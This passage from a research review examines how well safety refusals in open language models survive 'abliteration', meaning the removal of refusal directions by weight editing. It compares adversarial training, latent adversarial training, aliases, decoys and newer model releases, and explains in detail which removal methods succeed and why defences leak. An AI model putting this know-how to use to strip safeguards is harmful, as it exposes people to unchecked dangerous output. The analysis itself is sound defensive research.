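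The measured side effects were small. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points, and Llama 3 lost 3.7 points on a science test. The trained models refused 1% to 4% of harmless but dangerous-looking requests, compared with 2% to 5% before training. These requests came from the same benchmark as 150 of the training examples, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often. The models also resisted ordinary jailbreak prompts better. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

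Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call the resulting safety "denser" but say they did not measure its density directly. They also exclude fine-tuning attacks, as do Xie and colleagues, so neither set of results shows how well the new mechanisms would survive training on harmful answers.

### Adversarial training can also relocate or concentrate refusal

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, studied Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which attacks the model through its prompts. R2D2 trains the model on harmful requests with optimised suffixes and keeps updating the suffixes as the model changes. According to Yu and colleagues, such suffixes suppress the refusal direction, so this training may put pressure on the model similar to that of ablation.

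In a 7B model, R2D2 reduced the success of a fixed set of attacks to zero early in training. Lan and colleagues then looked for directions or small subspaces that controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's output on safe prompts. The best ones moved from late layers to early ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes the refusal representation as still low-dimensional after the move, and there was no sign that it had spread over many more directions.

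Moving refusal to another layer offers little protection against an attacker who estimates a direction at every layer and keeps the best one, as Arditi and colleagues did. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that ablation still succeeded 43.9% of the time in Llama 3 and 44.6% of the time in Mistral after R2D2, far more often than after training with the refusal direction ablated. R2D2 also made the models answer fewer harmless XSTest requests, with the share falling by 7.0 points in Llama 3 and 12.4 points in Mistral.

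At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a disturbance of limited size that makes the model more likely to misbehave, adds it to the activations in the residual stream, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this to disperse the refusal signal. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with two further-trained versions, one with disturbances in the token embeddings and the other in the residual stream at layer 4.

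They paired 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted the activations and took the singular value decomposition of the differences. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Where training added disturbances | Share of first component | Share of second component | Residual refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original) | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
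| Token embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Residual stream | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

The first two components account for about 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that refusal became more concentrated and therefore easier to remove. The evidence that it became easier to remove is weaker than the evidence for concentration, because the 95% confidence intervals for residual refusal in the two models overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%) and the difference could be due to chance.

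The change also looks smaller when measured by stable rank. If the shares refer to squared singular values, the stable rank is one divided by the first share, which gives 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 for the version with disturbed embeddings and 1.9 for the version with a disturbed residual stream. Residual refusal rises with stable rank across the three models, as the spreading hypothesis predicts, but three versions of one model are too few to establish a relationship.

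Ablating a direction from layer 14 worked best in all three versions, so refusal didn't move to another layer here. The model with latent adversarial training resisted the other models' directions better than its own, which was the most effective direction against every version. Testing this model with only the original direction would therefore have made it look more robust than it was. Xie and colleagues got similar results for a Llama 3 8B model with latent adversarial training, where ablation succeeded 87.5% of the time with the original direction and 91.0% with a re-estimated one.

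This training doesn't spread refusal, possibly because the search can add only a disturbance of limited size, which the model can resist by strengthening its existing refusal signal. Ablation removes that signal however strong it is, so the model has to use something else to refuse. None of these studies tests this explanation. Measuring the length of the difference in means before and after each kind of training could test it.

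### Aliases and decoys

Some defences try to hide the refusal direction from attackers without giving the model another way to refuse. Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* edits the weights to replace the activations that induce refusal with random aliases. The edit changes the matrices that write to the residual stream, then corrects the matrices that read from it so that the model behaves as before.

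In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit improved the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points and lowered MMLU performance by less than 0.5%. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the gap that abliteration causes by 14.70 points, more than any other defence Truong tested, but general ability fell more. The edit is meant to preserve the model's original behaviour, so there's no reason to expect it to make refusal depend on more mechanisms.

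Decoy directions instead cause the attacker to misestimate the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that one such defence reduced the success rate of an automated weight edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. It also describes decoy hardening, which doesn't stop the attacker from removing refusal but may limit harm by making the edited model give false answers to most dangerous requests.

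Hiding can be useful if attackers rely on one standard estimate, but a different estimate, or a removal method that doesn't estimate a direction, may get round it. Testing resistance only with the estimator the defence was built to defeat can't reveal this weakness.

Re-estimating the refusal direction doesn't always reveal a model's dependence on it either. Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B after circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Ablating the re-estimated direction succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but ablating the original direction succeeded 48.0% of the time. The training had apparently made the new estimate unreliable without removing the model's dependence on the old direction. In Llama 2 with the same defence, ablating the re-estimated direction succeeded 66.0% of the time and ablating the original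 7.9%, so refusal seems to have moved to a different direction. Testing only one of the two directions would therefore misjudge one of the models.

Xie and colleagues ran the most complete set of ablation tests, using the original direction, a re-estimated one and three alternatives. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko re-ranked the neurons and repeated directional ablation on their trained models. Abbas and colleagues measured both concentration and residual refusal, but on versions of only one model. None of them removed several directions at once from a model trained with its refusal mechanism disabled. Labunets remeasured stable rank and the effect of ablation in each copy of his model, but he had varied the refusals and left the mechanism intact. A further study could apply his measurements to Xie and colleagues' models at p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, and then remove two, three and more directions. This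 would show whether training had spread refusal in the p = 0.5 model or had only made a single direction harder to find.

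## Whether newer model releases resist refusal removal

Some people who edit open models report that removing a refusal direction, known as directional ablation, works less well on recent releases. The developer of one higher-rank removal method says that older models usually lose their refusals easily, but that directional ablation often fails on the latest generation. If each release gets more safety training than the one before, the extra training may have spread refusal over more directions. Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) tested whether newer releases are harder to edit by comparing older and newer models from the same families under the same conditions.

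### Five pairs of releases

Young used four pairs of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters and one pair of smaller models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. He applied three direction-based methods to every model, and a fourth to the small pair. The first removes the difference-in-means direction. The second removes only the part of that direction that is perpendicular to the average harmless activation, and keeps each matrix row at its original length. The third removes up to four directions found by clustering, as Piras and colleagues did.

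The higher-rank method fits a change to each matrix it edits, without estimating a refusal direction. The change keeps the matrix's outputs on harmless prompts as they were and moves its outputs on harmful prompts towards those on harmless prompts. It can have a rank of up to 50, compared with 1 to 6 for the direction-based edits.

An automated search tried many versions of each edit, with the same nominal budget for every model. To limit side effects, Young considered only versions that shifted the probabilities of the model's first token on harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount. From these, he chose the one that left the fewest refusals. He then measured how often the edited models still refused 972 held-out harmful prompts, using the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

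| Pair (older → newer) | Refusal before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After higher-rank removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → Qwen 3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
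| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After higher-rank removal, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. No newer model in the four larger pairs kept more refusal than its predecessor under every method. The direction-based methods also gave different results from each other. In the larger Qwen pair, residual refusal rose by 26.9 points with the difference-in-means direction and fell by 4.7 points with the clustered directions.

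### Chance variation between searches

Each search involves random choices, and Young ran every search on the larger models only once. On the small pair, he repeated all ten searches with a second random seed. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal after higher-rank removal with the first seed, but the difference was zero with the second.

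He used these repeats to estimate how far chance could have affected the larger models' results, under two assumptions. The first is that residual refusal varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9.2 points, whatever its level. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points.

The second assumption is that chance moves the log-odds of refusal by the same amount at every level, with a standard deviation of 0.83. In percentage terms this is roughly

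0.83 × p(1 − p),

where p is the refusal rate. It comes to 21 points for a model that refuses half of the prompts but only 4 points for one that refuses 5%.

The 34-point Qwen increase after higher-rank removal comes from comparing two single runs. It is about 2.7 standard deviations under the first assumption but only about 1.7 under the second, because the newer model's 40.4% alone then has a standard deviation of 20 points. The 26-point Gemma decrease has the same problem.

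The OLMo increase after direction-based removal is larger, at 36.9 points, and it averages three methods, so some of the chance variation cancels out. Its standard deviation is about 7 points under the first assumption and 14 under the second. It was the only change in residual refusal whose 95% interval excluded zero under both assumptions.

This makes the OLMo increase the best-supported result in the study, though it remains uncertain. The ten repeats can't show which assumption is better, and they come from models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. The estimated standard deviation is uncertain too, and at the upper end of its range, the OLMo increase would also be within chance variation under the second assumption.

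### The prompts behind the Gemma increase

After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model kept slightly more refusal than the older one, entirely because of one set of prompts. Young compiled these 200 prompts, out of 972, from public collections of requests for malicious code, and took the other 772 from four public benchmarks. The newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the code prompts but 6.8 points less on the benchmark prompts.

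One failed edit also contributed to the increase. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 4 left it refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than before the edit. Without that edit, the average change in the Gemma pair is a decrease of 1.1 points.

The OLMo increase was 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 points on the code prompts. The increase on the code prompts was small partly because many edited models refused none of them, which left little room for a difference.

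### What the OLMo pair implies about spreading

The separate results for the two OLMo models say more about spreading than the average does.

| Edit | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| One direction, difference in means | 33.5% | 68.3% |
| One direction, perpendicular to the harmless average | 3.6% | 65.0% |
| Up to four directions | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| Higher-rank edit | 13.3% | 10.8% |

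Removing one direction was nearly enough to stop the older model from refusing. In the newer one, Olmo 3.1, removing a single direction left about two thirds of the prompts refused, removing up to four left fewer, and the higher-rank edit left the fewest. One would expect this pattern if refusal had spread over several directions. The four-direction edit beat the better single-direction edit by 23 points in Olmo 3.1, and by no more than about 3 points in any of the other nine models. But even under the first assumption, 23 points is less than two standard deviations for a difference between single runs.

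The higher-rank result limits how far refusal could have spread. A change of up to 50 ranks in each edited matrix left slightly less refusal in Olmo 3.1 than in its predecessor. It also did little damage, as scores on five tests of general ability changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. If refusal did spread between the two releases, it spread widely enough to resist the removal of one to four directions but not a more flexible edit of the same kinds of matrix. That would have done little to hinder an attacker who can choose between the methods.

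The same result doesn't prove that refusal spread, because the higher-rank method fits a separate change to each matrix and could also succeed where refusal depends on one direction that the usual estimate misses. As Young points out, the two kinds of edit differ in what they optimise and how they search as well as in rank, so comparing them can't show how many dimensions refusal occupies. He didn't measure stable rank or search thoroughly for the best single direction in Olmo 3.1, the two checks that would help most to tell spreading from a poor estimate.

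### Explanations that need no spreading

#### Normalisation after a layer

The earlier argument that weight orthogonalization is equivalent to directional ablation assumes that each matrix writes straight to the residual stream. In both Gemma and both OLMo models, a normalisation step comes in between. It divides a matrix's output o by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ, so the stream receives

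y = γ ⊙ o / rms(o),

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Unequal gains can bring back part of a removed direction. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the edited matrix writes (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to it. Gains of 1 and 2 turn this into (−0.8, 1.2), which has a component of 0.48 along the refusal direction. Dividing by the size of the output rescales that component but doesn't remove it.

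Young corrected the second direction-based method so that it removes the component after the gains instead of before them. Residual refusal fell by 3.1 points in OLMo 2 and by 7.5 in Olmo 3.1. The gap between the two releases under this method shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the leak explains little of the OLMo increase.

The correction matters more in the Gemma pair, where it lowered residual refusal by 4.2 points in the older model and 19.9 in the newer one. But it also lowered Gemma 4's scores on the five ability tests by an average of 21.4 points, so some of the lost refusal may reflect general damage. Young didn't correct the other direction-based methods, which may still leak by different amounts in different releases.

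#### Outlier channels

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest and distort the estimated refusal direction. Suppose refusal depends only on the second coordinate, and activations average (1010, 5) on harmful prompts and (1000, 0) on harmless ones. The estimated direction is their normalized difference, (0.89, 0.45), which is dominated by the 1% change in the first coordinate. Ablating that direction leaves 80% of the refusal component and greatly changes the first coordinate, which could damage the model's other behaviour.

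The edit failed on Gemma 4. No version of it reduced refusal below 98 of the 100 prompts that guided the search until the side effects exceeded 30 times the limit. Other researchers have blamed outliers for similar failures in Gemma 3. Young found that 27 of Gemma 4's 120 learned gain vectors contained a value more than 20 times the layer's median, but so did 39 of 92 in Gemma 2, where the edit did reduce refusal. Extreme gains alone therefore can't explain the failure. They are also an unlikely explanation for the OLMo pair, because at most 3 of 128 vectors in either model had such a value. Young didn't measure outliers in the activations.

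#### Later layers that compensate

In ablation experiments that Young cites, later layers partly made up for a removed component. In a hypothetical model, a late layer might add 2 to the refusal coordinate whenever the coordinate is below 1. Before any edit, earlier layers raise the coordinate to 3 on harmful prompts, so the late layer does nothing. If an edit stops only the earlier layers from changing the coordinate, the late layer raises it from 0 to 2 and the model still refuses.

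Such a model has a backup in another layer but still uses only one direction, and its stable rank would be 1 before and after the edit. Young's search could vary the strength of a direction-based edit across layers and leave some layers unedited, so this kind of compensation was possible, but nobody has measured it in these models. A newer release could resist removal because it compensates more strongly, perhaps as a side effect of its depth or training, while using the same number of directions.

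#### More refusal to begin with

Before any edit, three of the newer models refused more often than their older counterparts, by 13.1 points in the larger Qwen pair, 16.4 in the smaller Qwen pair and 17.9 in Mistral Small. Subtracting these differences nearly eliminates the direction-based increase in both Qwen pairs and leaves Mistral Small with a decrease of 19.2 points. The OLMo increase hardly changes because the two unedited OLMo models refused about equally often.

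Subtracting the original difference in refusal rates can overcorrect, though. If an older model refuses 60% of prompts and a newer one refuses 80%, an edit that removes 90% of refusals from each leaves them at 6% and 8%. The newer model still refuses 2 points more, but subtracting the original 20-point difference makes it look 18 points easier to edit.

Young therefore also calculated, for each model, the share of originally refused prompts that it still refused after editing. After direction-based removal, this share was 43.4 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one. It was 13.5 points higher in the newer small model, though that difference could be due to chance. In the other three pairs, it rose or fell by less than 7 points. A higher refusal rate before editing thus explains much of the apparent resistance in the Qwen pairs but none of it in OLMo.

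### Judges and search budgets

Measured resistance also depends on how one identifies a refusal. The search counted refusals by looking for typical phrases in the first 100 tokens of an answer. Young found that this count agreed with WildGuard's on average over the 42 edited models in the main comparison, but for individual models the two differed by a mean of 7 points, in either direction. When applied to whole answers, the phrase count was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, because edited models often add warnings late in an answer that otherwise complies.

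The OLMo pair shows how this can reverse a conclusion. On the 100 prompts that guided the search, the phrase count after the higher-rank edit was 34 refusals for OLMo 2 and 48 for Olmo 3.1, which suggests that the newer model was harder to edit. On the held-out prompts, however, WildGuard labeled slightly fewer of the newer model's responses as refusals. A second language model used as a judge largely agreed with WildGuard. Under its labels, the direction-based increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, and the contrast between the two kinds of edit was nearly as large. No person checked the labels, so both judges could still be making the same error.

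An earlier comparison of removal tools, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), found a still larger disagreement between measures. A phrase count classed 72.2% of 900 answers as non-refusals, while a trained classifier gave 95.7%. By the phrase count, Qwen 3 8B kept 25 of 100 refusals after editing, and the older Qwen 2.5 7B kept 42. The 2026 comparison, which used a different newer model, Qwen 3.5 4B, found the older model easier to edit. Whether newer small Qwen models look more resistant therefore depends on the release and the test.

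The limit on side effects can matter as much as the judge. In Qwen 3.8, the best higher-rank edit left 98 refusals on the search prompts when Young halved the limit, 63 at the limit he had chosen, and 21 when he doubled it. The counts for Qwen 2.5 were 12, 10 and 8. The newer model therefore looks almost immune under the strictest limit, but only somewhat harder to edit than the older one under the loosest. Direction-based results were more stable, since in all four larger pairs the difference between releases kept the same sign at every limit Young tested from the chosen one up to ten times as high.

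The refusal left after a fixed search is also only an upper limit on what would remain after a better attack. Young tested eight edited models published by other people, and four of them refused less often than his own best edit of the same model. One version of Qwen 3.8 refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his best edit. A version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. The four models departed further from the original models' answers on harmless prompts, but their average test scores stayed within one point of the originals. All the tests turned off written reasoning before the answer, so they don't show how removal affects models whose refusals depend on it.

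### Twenty-four models of different sizes

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) compared a broader set of models, without pairing releases, to look for what predicts resistance. They removed refusal directions from 24 open models made by ten developers, with 0.6 billion to about one trillion parameters. The effect varied greatly between models and had no simple relation to size. Refusal fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, the largest, and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. It fell by 38.9 points in Qwen 3 8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen 3 14B, which, as noted earlier, resists some methods but not others.

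Hadetskyi and colleagues report that safety training method and architecture best predict how much refusal a model loses. Models whose safety training relied on DPO lost the most, with a median of about 30 points. The researchers describe losses of 5 to 8 points as typical after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Two Mistral models with undisclosed training lost less than 1 point.

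The link with DPO fits the OLMo 2 checkpoints, where refusal became easier to ablate after the DPO stage. It also fits Young's earlier comparison, in which a model trained only with DPO kept 2 of 100 refusals, the fewest of eight models. But that model's developers had not trained it specifically for safety, so it may have had little refusal to lose.

The groups in the larger study are also too small and uneven to separate the effect of the training method from that of the developer. All six GRPO models belong to the Qwen 3 family, including the 8B model that lost 38.9 points. The three DPO models come from two developers. Differences in developers' data or base models could produce the same pattern.

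Architecture is a weaker predictor. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. These models resisted removal somewhat more on average than ordinary models, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that refusal in trillion-parameter models is spread widely over layers and experts, so editing a narrow band of middle layers is no longer enough to remove it. Their main evidence is that editing only the layers with the strongest refusal signal removed much less refusal than editing the same number of layers spread through the model. But the difference was about as large in two 8-billion-parameter models as in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so it isn't specific to very large models. The comparison also doesn't measure how refusal is divided among experts.

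Kimi K2 is still in the group most susceptible to refusal removal, even though its refusal is spread over layers. In this respect it resembles the first invented model, in which ten layers wrote to one coordinate.

Refusal in Kimi K2 seems to be partly specific to the subject. When Hadetskyi and colleagues targeted refusal on one subject, it fell from 100% to 7%, while refusal on five others stayed between 44% and 100%. The separation was weaker on a second set of prompts, where refusal fell by 37 points on the target subject and by 6 to 24 points on the others. In five other models, the refusal directions for different subjects had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.94. These results are evidence that refusal involves several related directions, as Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal, but not that the number of directions is linked to the amount of safety training.

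All the scores come from one removal technique and a phrase count. The study also focused on removing refusal for one subject at a time, so a model could seem resistant because the direction for that subject was poorly estimated. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that other tools can remove refusal from models that resisted their technique, but those tools remove it for all subjects at once.

### Release date as a measure of dose

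Even a reliable difference between an older and a newer release would be weak evidence about the effect of more safety training, because much else changes between releases. The newer Qwen models in Young's study replace most of their ordinary attention layers with a different type, and Olmo 3.1 limits how far back in the text most of its attention layers can reach. Four of the five newer models also accept images. The newer small model has 4 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in its predecessor. Any of these differences could change how well a given edit removes refusal.

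A later release hasn't necessarily had more safety training, either. Before editing, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 27.0 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on the malicious-code prompts, but 5.7 points lower on the public ones. That looks more like a change in what the model refuses than a general increase in refusal. Higher refusal on public benchmarks can also result from training on those prompts or close copies of them. All four benchmarks came out before the oldest model in the study, so every developer could have trained on them.

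OLMo is the pair with published training data, and the data don't clearly show that the newer release had more safety training. The supervised data for both releases include about 50,000 prompts from the same safety dataset, which WildGuard's developers used to train that classifier and released with it. That part of the safety training was about equal, although the releases could differ in their other safety data and in later training stages. The two models also refused almost the same share of harmful prompts before editing.

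More varied refusals are at least as plausible an explanation for the OLMo increase as more numerous ones. Young suggests that Labunets's finding about varied openings may explain it. The supervised data are public, so researchers could check part of this by counting how often the most common refusal opening occurs in each dataset, without editing either model. If its share is much smaller in the Olmo 3.1 data, they could then test whether the stable rank of the model's activations also rose.
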